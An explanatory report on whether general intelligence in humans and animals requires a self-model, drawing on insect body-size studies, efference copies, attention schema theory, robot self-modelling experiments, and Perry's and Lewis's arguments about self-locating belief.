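# Does general intelligence in humans and animals require a self-model?

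## What would it mean for intelligence to require a self-model?

General intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of problems, including new ones. A self-model is a system's representation of itself, which it uses to predict, choose or learn. Human adults have both. They can learn chess, mend a bicycle and settle a quarrel, and they know roughly how tall they are, what they have forgotten and where they spent last summer. Psychologists, philosophers and animal behaviour researchers disagree about whether general intelligence depends on a self-model. AI researchers face the same question, because the systems they build may come to solve as wide a range of problems as people do without representing themselves as people do.

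Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same terms differently. "General intelligence" has two established meanings, "self-model" covers several kinds of representation, and "require" can mean anything from logical necessity to a mild advantage.

### Breadth and the g factor

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, start from an old description of general intelligence as the capacity to get along well in all sorts of situations. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, emphasizes learning, saying that a general intelligence can acquire competence in any domain, given enough time and information. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. All three accounts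 involve breadth, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else has great skill and almost no general intelligence.

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for a statistical finding. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor is a statistical factor that summarises these correlations. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, which also describes a dispute over whether g is a real attribute that causes good performance or only a consequence of it. On either view, researchers calculate g from differences between individuals, and it does not measure how general any one person's intelligence is. Some invented scores illustrate this, where each number is the percentage of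 problems that a person solved.

| Person | Word puzzles | Number puzzles | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | | | |
| Ana | 92 | 84 | 8 |
| Ben | 88 | 80 | 6 |
| Cal | 84 | 76 | 4 |
| Dov | 80 | 72 | 2 |
| **Group 2** | | | |
| Eva | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Fay | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Gil | 76 | 84 | 76 |
| Hal | 76 | 76 | 84 |

In Group 1, whoever does better on one test does better on all of them, so a single factor accounts for every difference between the four people. Yet all four people are nearly helpless in a maze. In Group 2, the correlation between any two tests is zero, so there is no g factor, but everyone copes with every test.

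Something like Group 2 appears in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people and found no dominant factor, since none explained more than about 12% of the variance. Some participants were still very general, meaning that they reliably solved the mazes up to some level of difficulty and failed only beyond it.

That notion of generality can be defined exactly. Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an individual solves. Capability is the area under this curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫h·ψ(h)dh, and generality is 1/S. Someone who solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has Ψ = 5, M = 12.5 and S = 0, and is therefore perfectly general despite having modest capability. Someone who solves a random half of the problems up to difficulty 10 has the same capability but is less general, with M = 25 and S = 5. A creature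 can therefore be general without being very capable, which matters when a comparison includes toddlers and crows.

The g factor is also a poor guide to how a single mind works. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults each perform nine tasks on about 100 days. They checked whether a person who did unusually well on one task on a given day also did unusually well on the others. The g factor was much less prominent in these day-to-day variations than in the differences between people, and it shrank further once the researchers removed the effects of practice. So even if people with high g turned out to know themselves better than other people do, that would not show that anyone uses self-knowledge to solve problems. The same caution applies to the g factors that researchers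 have calculated for some animal species.

### Fitting one's body and representing it

An insect could cross gaps in a twig by stretching out its front legs and climbing across if they touch the other side. Large insects of this kind would cross wider gaps than small ones, so an observer could estimate an insect's leg length from the gaps it crosses. But the insect would not need to store or consult a representation of its size, because the length of its legs directly affects whether they touch the other side.

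Fruit flies judge the width of a gap by eye and start the strenuous climb across only if they see a chance of making it. Flies vary in size, so each has to learn its own. According to *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion*, a newly hatched fly starts with a default of "very large" and corrects it using the way edges in the scene shift across its eyes as it walks. Flies without this visual experience attempt gaps that are far too wide to cross. Experienced small flies give up on gaps that their larger siblings still try.

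In the most telling experiment, researchers at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz used a computer screen to reduce the apparent motion of the scene. The flies learned that they were smaller than they really were and made fewer attempts to climb. The learning also lasts. In the university's *Memory research*, flies that spent three days in the light and then 21 days in the dark made as many attempts as three-day-old flies. Locusts also misjudge their size after the moult that makes them adults. *Self body-size perception in an insect* reports that they keep their larval estimate until experience corrects it.

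The screen changed the flies' stored representation of their body size without changing their bodies. That representation could therefore be wrong, which isn't possible for a reflex that works through the legs without storing a representation of their length.

A sceptic could still argue that the stored quantity is a learned threshold for climbing, not a representation of size. In *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, Khvatov (2026) argues that an animal represents its own size only if size works as a variable in the task, which the animal relates to an obstacle before it commits to an action. Experimenters also have to rule out habits and learned rules about particular stimuli. The flies calibrate themselves through ordinary walking and need no practice at crossing gaps, so they meet this standard fairly well and have a self-model, though a very small one.

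The fly's self-model is also limited because nothing suggests that the fly grasps that the size it has stored is its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* entry reserves that term for awareness of oneself *as* oneself. A man who admires a baby in an old photograph, without realising that he was the baby, is aware of someone who happens to be him, but he is not self-conscious in this sense. The fly doesn't need to know whose size it has stored, since it uses the estimate only to steer its own legs.

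### Kinds of self-model

Five kinds of self-model come up repeatedly in the evidence:

- A *bodily self-model* represents one's own body and what its movements do, including its size, posture and reach. A hiker with a tall rucksack uses one when she ducks lower than usual under a branch.
- *Self-location* is representing which place, time or individual in the represented world is oneself. The "you are here" arrow on a town map does this job. Without the arrow the map may be perfectly accurate, and a visitor still cannot tell which way to turn.
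- *Metacognition* is monitoring one's own knowledge, memory or uncertainty and acting on the result. A cook who is unsure whether he has salted the soup tastes it before adding more.
- A *self-concept* represents oneself as one individual among others and is available to thought. A passenger who thinks "I am the only one here who speaks Polish" and offers to translate is using hers.
- An *autobiographical self* represents oneself as having a particular past and future. Someone who remembers breaking a leg on a ski slope, and turns down next winter's trip because of it, has one.

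Having a state is different from representing it. DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, gives the example of a newborn who feels pain before she has any awareness of herself as the one in pain. Morin (2017), in *Toward a Glossary of Self-related Terms*, likewise says that an organism can have a self without knowing about it. The definitions above leave open whether a self-model is conscious.

Researchers also divide self-models in other ways. Khvatov, for example, distinguishes three levels. The lowest is the body's implicit organisation of its own movement. The middle level is "minimal self-related awareness", in which an animal takes its body or actions into account before it acts. The highest is reflective self-consciousness, in which the self becomes an object of thought and narrative. In this report's terms, the two lower levels are largely bodily self-models, while the highest combines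 the self-concept with the autobiographical self.

DeGrazia distinguishes four types. His "bodily agential self-awareness" combines the bodily self-model with self-location. He illustrates its beginnings with an infant who finds that when she touches her foot, she feels it in both hand and foot, but when she touches a block, she feels it only in her hand. His "introspective awareness" includes metacognition and also noticing that one is angry or hungry. "Narrative identity" is close to the autobiographical self. "Social self-awareness", the grasp of one's own position among allies and rivals, has no exact counterpart in the list above. It resembles a self-concept, but an animal might keep track of its rank without being able to think about itself in any other way.

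These choices affect what counts as evidence. DeGrazia treats an animal's awareness of its own uncertainty as a type of self-awareness. Khvatov holds that metacognition may interact with self-representation but does not automatically amount to it. The two could agree on every detail of an experiment and still disagree about whether the animal had represented itself.

### Four claims about dependence

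"Intelligence requires a self-model" can mean that a self-model is *logically necessary*, so that a general intelligence without one would be a contradiction. Kant held something like this about thought, arguing that all thought must be attributable to a thinker, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. A coherent imaginary case is enough to refute a claim of logical necessity. Suppose a creature chose every action by looking it up in a gigantic table that listed a good action for every possible sequence of observations. It could solve any problem the table covered without representing itself, even if whoever compiled the table needed a self-model.

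A definition can make the logical claim true without any evidence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes an early definition under which an AGI must possess "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". Under that definition, a system without self-understanding would not be an AGI however many problems it solved, but we would have learned nothing about how problems get solved. Burnell and colleagues also include metacognition in their list of ten faculties of general intelligence, but they offer the list as a testable hypothesis about what a system needs for the tasks most people can do. Defining general intelligence by breadth alone also leaves the question open to testing.

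The giant table would be useless as a design because a hundred yes-or-no observations can occur in about 10³⁰ different sequences, and no brain could store an entry for each. Creatures with limited memory, energy and time to learn might therefore have no way to achieve breadth without a self-model, which would make one *practically necessary*. Only a real creature, or a machine that someone could build, could refute this claim. The example of humans doesn't establish it either. Bakshi notes that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, and tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to have.

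A weaker claim is that a self-model is *useful*. A fly that has not learned its size wastes effort on gaps too wide for it to cross, but it still walks and climbs. Comparing performance with and without a self-model is enough to show that it is useful, but many things that improve performance are dispensable.

A self-model could instead be a *by-product* of intelligence. A creature that becomes good at modelling its surroundings will keep encountering itself, because it is present in every scene and affects every outcome. Burnell and colleagues remark that knowledge of one's own abilities and limits could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. In that case, every highly intelligent creature might have a self-model, even though none needed one to become intelligent. The debate about consciousness and intelligence has the same structure. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria,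 Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) hold that the two are independent in principle, but that the features theorists take as signs of consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence needs.

### Dissociations, failed tests and correlations

The clearest evidence that intelligence does not require a self-model would be a dissociation, a case in which one ability is present while another is absent or badly impaired. Burnell and colleagues mention that in humans, learning skills can dissociate from learning facts. If a patient can acquire a new skill but cannot retain new facts, then retaining new facts is not necessary for acquiring that skill. Similarly, a single well-established case of broad problem-solving without a self-model would show that intelligence does not require one. A detailed self-model in a creature that can solve very little would show only that a self-model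 is not enough for intelligence.

It is hard to find a clear case of general intelligence without a self-model. A patient who has lost most of her autobiographical self may still have an intact bodily self-model, so her case is evidence only about whether intelligence requires an autobiographical self. The tests of intelligence also have to be broad, because a preserved talent for crosswords is little evidence of general intelligence. And an adult who remains intelligent after losing a self-model may have needed it as a child to learn.

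The absence must also be real, and failing a test does not establish that. Khvatov lists reasons an animal that represents itself might still fail a mirror test, which requires it to treat its reflection as itself. It may rely more on smell or touch than on sight, be unable to reach the relevant part of its body, or have no interest in reaching it. A task's format can also artificially lower or raise human and AI scores, as Burnell and colleagues point out. Suppose half the animals in a group have an ability, a test detects it in 60% of those that have it, and no animal without it ever passes. An animal that fails still has a 29% chance of having the ability. In real tests, some animals also pass for the wrong reasons, such as habit or unintended cues from the experimenter.

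Correlations across species are weaker evidence still. If every species good at solving new problems also did well on tests of self-representation, a self-model might be practically necessary, but it might also be a by-product, or a third factor such as a large brain or a complicated social life might produce both. Shared ancestry alone can also produce a correlation. Mammals have hair and make milk, for example, but making milk doesn't require hair. Closely related species may have inherited both problem-solving ability and self-representation from a single ancestor, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

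An experiment avoids most of these difficulties if it alters only the animal's self-model. The experiment on the Mainz flies is a rare example. Misjudging their size changed how often the flies tried to climb, which shows that they use the estimate in that one decision.

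## Does controlling a body and attention require a model of oneself?

Fruit flies use their stored body size to decide whether to climb across a gap. Every animal that moves also has a more basic problem, because its own movements change what it senses. When a woman turns her head to the left, the room slides to the right across her field of view, much as it would if the room had turned. One way to tell the difference is to predict the effect of her own movement and subtract it from what she sees. A system that does this has at least a simple bodily self-model.

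### Subtracting one's own movement

In 1950 the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt tested this idea on hoverflies. They placed a fly inside a drum painted with vertical stripes. When they turned the drum to the right, the fly turned right too. This reflex keeps a fly on course. If a gust spins it left, the scene shifts right, and the fly turns right until it is back on its old heading. Yet a fly in a motionless drum could turn right on its own. The stripes then swept left across its eyes, and the reflex should have turned the fly back to the left, but it didn't.

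When a fly moves of its own accord, it may switch the reflex off, or it may leave the reflex on and subtract the image motion that its own turn should cause. To test this, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated the fly's head 180 degrees about the long axis of its body and fixed it there. This swapped the positions of the left and right eyes, so the scene moved across them in the opposite direction. A fly that had switched off its reflex would still have turned normally. Instead, once the flies began to turn, they kept going round in tight circles.

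On the subtraction account, the nervous system sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it, which von Holst and Mittelstaedt called an *efference copy*. It uses the copy to predict how the image will shift. The fly subtracts this predicted shift from the shift its eyes register and responds to the remainder as movement of the world. Neuroscientists now call the component that makes such predictions a *forward model*.

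The table works through an example, counting shifts to the right as positive.

| Situation | Predicted shift | Registered shift | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly turns 30° right, drum still | −30° | −30° | 0° |
| Fly stays put, drum turns 10° right | 0° | +10° | +10° |
| Fly turns 30° right, drum turns 10° right | −30° | −20° | +10° |
| Fly with twisted head turns 30° right, drum still | −30° | +30° | +60° |

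The remainder matches the drum's movement in every row except the last, where the fly gets the signal that a drum turning 60° to the right would normally produce. The reflex turns the fly further right, which increases the error, so it circles.

An animal needs more than a copy of a motor command to predict how a movement will change what it sees. "Turn 30° right" is an instruction to muscles, and its effect on the image depends on how the eyes sit on the body. The hoverfly's forward model predicts this effect correctly only if the fly's head is the right way up. The model can therefore be wrong, as the fruit fly's estimate of its size can, but the hoverfly did not correct it during the experiment.

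Human eye movements work the same way. If you close one eye and gently press the corner of the other through its lid, the room seems to jump, even though it looks still during a much larger ordinary eye movement. The finger moves the eye without the usual command, so the brain has no predicted motion to subtract from what the eye sees.

An animal could also tell its own movement from movement around it without subtraction. When it turns, the whole scene shifts together, whereas a passing predator shifts only part of it. Its organs of balance also register turns of the head, whatever caused them. Neither cue requires a copy of the command, but both arrive only once the movement is under way, whereas a copy is available beforehand. That is a large advantage to an animal that has to react quickly, though it doesn't show that every animal needs one.

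The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker drew a bolder conclusion in *The Liabilities of Mobility* (2005). A mobile animal's eyes, ears and skin are on body parts that swivel and bend, so a single step disturbs several senses in different ways. Separate reflexes could correct each disturbance, but deciding what to do next is harder. To weigh a rustle on its left against food straight ahead, the animal has to place both in the same space. Merker argued that a centralised brain solves this problem by constructing a stable world with the body in it and keeping the corrections out of awareness, so people see a steady room without noticing the calculations that steady it. He proposed that consciousness first arose in this way.

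If Merker is right, animals need a bodily self-model and self-location because they move, not because they solve a wide range of problems. Every intelligent animal that moves would have both, but so would many animals that are not very intelligent, so comparing species could not show whether intelligence itself depends on them. Merker's argument also gives no reason to expect a self-model in something intelligent that never had to move.

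### Bodies that get in the way

An animal can use a forward model without treating its body as an object with a size and a weight. Several experimenters have therefore designed tasks that seem to require animals to treat their bodies this way.

Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik (2017) asked Asian elephants to stand on a mat, pick up a stick and hand it to a person. In test trials, a rope tied the stick to the mat, so an elephant could hand it over only after stepping off. In control trials, the stick was loose. The elephants stepped off in roughly 88% of test trials and 6% of control trials.

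The elephants might have been responding to the tug of the rope. Rita Lenkei, Péter Pongrácz and colleagues (2021) controlled for this when they gave dogs a similar task. They attached the object either to the mat under the dog or to the ground. The dog felt resistance in both conditions, but stepping off the mat helped only in the first. The dogs left the mat more often and sooner in that condition. So resistance alone does not explain their behaviour, although it may have been how they noticed that something was wrong.

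Sridhar Ravi and colleagues (2020) filmed bumblebees flying through gaps of different widths. When a gap was narrower than a bee's wingspan, the bee turned and went through sideways, which works because a bee's body is shorter than its wingspan. Bees from one colony vary in size, so a 27-millimetre gap is easy for a bee with a 24-millimetre wingspan, but a bee with a 30-millimetre wingspan has to turn. The bees also spent longer swaying from side to side in front of the opening when the gap was narrower relative to their own wingspan.

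Khvatov requires an animal to relate its weight or other bodily properties to the obstacle before it commits itself, just as he does for size. The property also has to vary between individuals or trials, so that experimenters can see whether behaviour changes with it. He finds it especially informative when an animal inspects several openings and first tries to enter the one it fits. The behaviour also has to carry over to new shapes and positions. To exclude simpler rules, experimenters can offer a small opening that the animal fits through beside a larger one that it doesn't, such as a long, low slot. An animal that simply prefers big openings will try the slot.

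He also grades the evidence. In mat tasks, it is strong if the animal moves off the mat before any failed pull and does the same with unfamiliar objects, but only suggestive if the animal waits until it feels resistance. Stepping off by chance, or because a person gave a command, is weak evidence. By these standards, the bees do well on individual scaling and on inspecting before acting. The dogs' result is harder to grade because a dog that has already pulled has had feedback.

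The main rival explanation is learned calibration. A bee that has often knocked its wings against leaves may have learned which gaps lead to collisions, without storing its wingspan. Big bees knock their wings in wider gaps than small bees do, so each bee would learn a rule that fits its own body. Calibration would therefore also produce individual scaling, which looks like the best evidence for a representation of size.

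Transfer to other activities better distinguishes a learned rule from a stored body size. A rule learned from collisions in gaps should help a bee with gaps and little else, whereas a stored wingspan could also help it choose where to land or how to enter a flower. The Mainz fruit flies provide evidence of this kind, since they learned their size by walking and used it for climbing. Khvatov accepts that his whole framework would be in doubt if calibration and learning from reward could explain everything that bodily properties explain. The distinction may not be sharp, though, because calling a learned quantity "calibration" does little to rule out a body model if that quantity guides many different actions and changes when the body changes.

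The tests of elephants, dogs and bees bear only on the bodily self-model, not on a self-concept or an autobiographical self.

### Metzinger's self-model and Graziano's attention schema

The mat and gap tests each involve a single bodily property, but many theorists suppose that an animal combines such information into one model of itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger built a theory of subjective experience on this idea in *Being No One* (2003). He holds that there are no selves, only organisms that represent themselves as wholes. He calls this representation "transparent" because the organism cannot recognise it as a representation, and so takes itself to be in direct contact with a self.

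Metzinger also sees the self-model as a tool that makes information about the whole organism available in one place, so that the organism can control its body, predict its own behaviour and keep track of its relation to the things around it. A person reaching for a cup represents both the cup and herself as reaching for it. In people, the model includes the body, self-location, thoughts and personal history.

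Bodily illusions fit part of this theory. In a 2007 experiment by Bigna Lenggenhager, Metzinger and colleagues, participants wore video goggles that showed their own body from behind, as if it stood in front of them. An experimenter stroked their backs, and they saw the strokes land on the body in front. When sight and touch matched, participants tended to feel that this body was theirs. When the experimenters then moved them and asked them to return to their original position, they drifted towards where they had seen the body. Their sense of where they were no longer matched where they stood, so self-location must rest on a representation that can be wrong.

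The experiment does not show that people have a single, unified model, or that they would act less intelligently without one. Hoffmann, Lanillos and colleagues (2020), in *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self*, point out that terms such as "body schema" and "body image" are umbrella labels for various observations, not names of known mechanisms. The brain may have many partial models that are usually consistent with each other. A control system can work well with partial models, so evidence of bodily prediction does little to support Metzinger's more ambitious claims.

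The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes a self-model with a narrower function. Attention strengthens some signals in the brain at the expense of others, as when a driver looking for a street name stops noticing the shop windows. According to Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain uses a simplified model of attention to help control it, much as it uses a simplified model of the arm to help control the arm. This model, the attention schema, represents what one is attending to and how that is likely to change, but leaves out the neurons. Of the usual kinds of self-model, it is closest to metacognition, although it monitors only attention.

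Graziano gives the schema a second role, as the information people draw on when they say they are aware of something. Because the schema contains no detail about nerve cells, people describe their awareness as private and not quite physical. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates the two roles and argues that the first does not establish the second, because a model of attention might improve control without explaining why people talk about awareness as they do. Only the first role, controlling attention, matters for the question of intelligence. Here Graziano claims only that the schema is useful, since he predicts that attention can exist without one but will be harder to control.

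### Networks that predict themselves

Researchers can train the same artificial network with and without a schema, a comparison they cannot make in brains. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) did this in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* with small groups of agents playing cooperative games. In one game the agents had to avoid wandering ghosts, and in another two agents cleaned a maze together. The schema, a small network with a memory, learned to predict the output of the agent's own attention and could switch parts of that attention off.

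Liu and colleagues compared this design with four others. One had no extra network. The other three had an extra network before, after or alongside attention, but it didn't model attention. These three designs rule out the simplest objection, that any extra network would have helped. Across ten training runs, agents with a schema did best in the ghost game, and agents with a version of the schema also did best in the maze. But Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal", so agents without a schema did nearly as well.

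Modelling oneself can also change what there is to model. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, to classify small photographs and to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Some networks also had to predict the activity of their own hidden units. Training minimised a combined error,

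L = w₁C + (w₂/n)·Σ(â − a)²,

where C is the error on the main task, a is the actual activity of a hidden unit, â is the network's prediction of it, n is the number of units and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts. A network can shrink the second term by predicting better, but it can also do so by making its activity easier to predict. A weather forecaster who could control the weather would have the same two options.

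Self-prediction simplified the networks on all three tasks, narrowing the spread of the final layer's weights and lowering an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively used. In most cases, a heavier emphasis on self-prediction simplified the network further. Accuracy stayed level or fell slightly on the digits and photographs, and rose slightly on the reviews. The smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task at all when the emphasis on self-prediction was high. The comparison networks had no second task, so a different extra task might have simplified them as much.

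Simpler networks might be easier for others to predict, which could matter for cooperation. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano tested this with pairs of image classifiers in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). One network produced a record of its attention while it classified pictures, and the other judged whether the record was genuine or scrambled. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

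| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender has a schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender has no schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the sender a schema added 18 to 26 percentage points. Giving the receiver one added about 10 points when the sender also had one, and less than 2 when it did not. Partial η², the share of variance a factor accounts for after the effects of the other factors are set aside, was 0.57 for the sender's schema and 0.09 for the receiver's. So a schema mostly made a network easier to read, and to a lesser extent made it better at reading others.

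The schema networks used a mask that set many attention scores to zero, and the control networks did not. Scrambling may be easier to spot in a sparse pattern, so the mask, rather than self-prediction, could explain even the larger effect. Testing a network with the mask but without self-prediction would have helped to settle this.

Classifiers with and without a schema were equally good at their main task, recognising pictures, both before and after Farrell and colleagues retrained them on new ones. In a final test, a very simple game, two networks coloured an image together and lost points for colouring the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, 16% more than the 1.76 earned by pairs without schemas. Mixed pairs earned 1.91.

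Researchers have since extended the approach. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) describes an attention schema for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a network that intervenes on its own internal parts and learns from the results, instead of only predicting its activity. The 2023 and 2024 experiments, which are early results from small networks, suggest that a self-model can help agents coordinate but provide little evidence that it helps a single agent solve problems.

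### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers usually give a robot a description of its body. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to work out how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, measured how its body tilted and generated several candidate models that could explain the result. It then chose a movement for which the candidates predicted different results. After repeating this process, it used the best model to devise a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

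*Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) groups that model, which predicted tilt, with other early self-models that each served a particular task. Lipson's group at Columbia University went on to build models of the whole body. According to Columbia Engineering, a robot arm in a 2022 study took about three hours to learn which space it would fill in any posture, accurate to within about 1% of its workspace.

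That system needed five depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used a single ordinary camera. A four-jointed arm moved while the camera recorded 12,000 images, and a network learned to predict from the joint angles which points in space the arm would occupy. The arm could then search for joint angles that would put its tip on a target, and plan a path round obstacles by checking whether its predicted body would hit them. After the researchers fitted a bent part, the model's predictions no longer matched the camera's view, but further training on images of the damaged arm made them accurate again. The method depended on uncluttered images, since *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that the originals had plain white backgrounds.

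A robot that shares a room with others must also work out which body is its own, a task called self-location, before it learns a model of its body from sight. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid robot its joint angles and a camera view of itself beside a person or, in simulation, beside an identical robot, without telling it which figure it was. It learned to match its current joint angles to a figure in the current frame and not to figures from other moments. People similarly tell their own movements from someone else's by noticing when what they see doesn't match their motor commands.

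The robot picked out its own body more than 99% of the time, even beside its double. It then learned a three-dimensional model of that body and used it to reach for a lamp, succeeding in 44 of 50 attempts. Chen and colleagues also trained it on data in which some labels identified the wrong figure as the robot. With every label correct, the overlap between the predicted and actual body was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.77 with 80% of the labels correct and to 0.11 with half. So for a robot that learns about its body by watching it, a good bodily self-model depends on self-location. A robot with a fixed camera on its own arm and nobody else in view would not need to pick itself out.

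Columbia Engineering quotes Lipson as saying that if robots are to become independent, "it's essential that they learn to simulate themselves". The experiments support a weaker claim. Hu and colleagues showed that their model predicted images of the arm better than picking a random image or the one with the most similar joint angles. This shows that the model is accurate, but it doesn't show that an arm without one would fail. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, made a more practical comparison on a six-jointed arm. Their learned model predicted the position of the arm's tip with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, against 11.7 for a standard model they had calibrated. Since the standard model also represents the robot's body, the comparison shows the value of learning a self-model over being given one, but doesn't show what a robot could do without either.

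### Controllers with no self-model built in

Robots can walk without any component that predicts their own bodies. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network by trial and error to increase its reward, and the trained network converts sensor readings directly into motor commands. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked inside such networks in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*. They trained simulated four-legged robots to walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, in repeated cycles, and trained other robots on a single behaviour for just as long.

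In the robots that kept switching between behaviours, a large group of units changed little from one behaviour to the next, while the rest reorganised. This stable group grew to about 80 of the 150 units in the first layer. Robots that only walked developed no comparable group but still walked successfully. The pattern also appeared in a six-legged robot and a robot arm. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group a "self", reasoning that the body is the only thing all the tasks have in common.

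The researchers then tested what the stable group of units does when a robot learns a new behaviour. Scrambling these units hurt performance more than scrambling the same number of other units, while freezing them, so that they could not change, did less harm than freezing others. The differences were modest. When the researchers resampled their matched comparisons, about 91% of the resamples favoured the predicted effect of scrambling and 93% favoured that of freezing, although both figures were above 99% in a rank-based analysis.

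The evidence doesn't establish that this group of stable units is a self-model. The four-legged robots' bodies stayed the same throughout training, but so did the flat ground, friction and gravity. The units might instead encode how legs push against a floor, or general features of movement that belong to neither body nor world. Changing the robot's legs but not the ground, and then the ground but not the legs, would show which of these the units encode.

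Still, the contrast between the two groups of robots is relevant to whether a self-model is necessary. A robot that does one thing can adapt to its body without representing it separately, but one that does several things with the same body benefits from storing what it learns about the body separately from what it learns about each task. The first case is like an insect that can cross gaps that suit its legs without storing their length. If the stable units do represent the body, then a bodily self-model can arise without anyone designing one, because it avoids relearning the body for each task. Such a model would then be more likely in systems with a wide range of abilities. But three behaviours are a very narrow range, and no one has shown that a controller needs these units to learn them.

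## Do planning and thinking require a representation of oneself?

The walking robots converted sensor readings directly into movements, but people also act on what they have read, heard or worked out. Suppose a notice asks the tenant of flat 12 to move his car. He will not move it unless he realises that the notice refers to him. Many philosophers have concluded from cases like this that action depends on thinking about oneself *as* oneself, which the man admiring his own baby photograph failed to do.

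### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a tall supermarket counter to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and Perry finally realised that the sack was in his own cart. He stopped and straightened the sack.

Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess". The word "I" is an *indexical*, a word like "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry argued that no other term could replace "I" in the explanation of why he stopped. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Any other description of him has the same problem.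 If he had seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for another shopper, he could have thought "he is making a mess" about the right man and walked faster instead of stopping.

Times and places work the same way. A professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. A hiker who wrote the guidebook to a wilderness can still be lost in it, because he can't learn from the book which of three lakes he is standing beside.

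Perry concluded that what someone believes is different from the state of mind in which they believe it, and that the state of mind explains what they do. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state of mind and will look in their own cart, although each believes something about a different person. His conclusion doesn't imply that every action needs a thought about oneself. Perry deliberately pushed his cart round the counter for several laps while thinking that the culprit was someone else.

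In the same year, David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gave an argument about knowledge. He treated a proposition as a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true. Learning a proposition rules out the worlds outside the set. Now imagine two gods who know exactly which world, w, they inhabit. They therefore know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Each still has two possibilities open:

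(w, the god on the tallest mountain) or (w, the god on the coldest mountain).

Neither god can work out which one he is from the propositions true in their world, because those propositions are true for both gods. Lewis concluded that believing something means ascribing a property to oneself. Some properties, such as living in a world where a certain glue dissolves in acetone, belong to everybody in a world if they belong to anybody, and believing that one has such a property amounts to believing an ordinary proposition. Believing that one lives on the tallest mountain does not, because only one of the gods lives there.

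If Lewis is right, even a perfect world model leaves out self-location, so a system that needs self-location must get it some other way, usually through perception. A system may not always need it. In Lewis's example, one god throws manna and the other throws thunderbolts, and neither knows which god he is, though Lewis doesn't explain how they manage this. But at least some choices depend on self-location. If both gods decided that the thunderbolts should stop, neither would know whether he was the one who had to stop.

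### Creatures that never represent themselves

Perry later gave a reason to think that many actions don't require a representation of oneself. In "Thought without Representation" (1986), he imagined a small community whose members never travel or hear from anywhere else. When one of them sees rain, he says "It is raining", and the others shut their windows. The remark is about the place where they live, but they have no name for that place and don't need one, because the rain they talk about and the windows they shut are always in the same place.

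When a frog sees a fly within reach, it may not have to work out whose reach that is, because the eyes that see the fly and the tongue that catches it belong to the same frog. *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* applies Perry's idea to experience in general, arguing that representing the perceiver would be a needless burden because an animal always perceives from its own perspective.

The argument assumes that the creature's senses inform it about the same body that its muscles move, and that it has no other source of information about that body. The conclusion follows if both assumptions are true, but the second stops being true once the villagers buy a radio. When they hear that a storm is approaching Hilltown, they can't decide what to do unless they know whether they live there. Maps, gossip, mirrors and written records create the same difficulty, as would a document that an AI system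 reads about itself. An animal that learns only through its own senses might therefore get by without representing itself, but one that also learns from maps or from what others tell it needs self-location. These sources greatly widen the range of problems a creature can solve, which is a good reason to think self-location is practically necessary for a general intelligence like ours.

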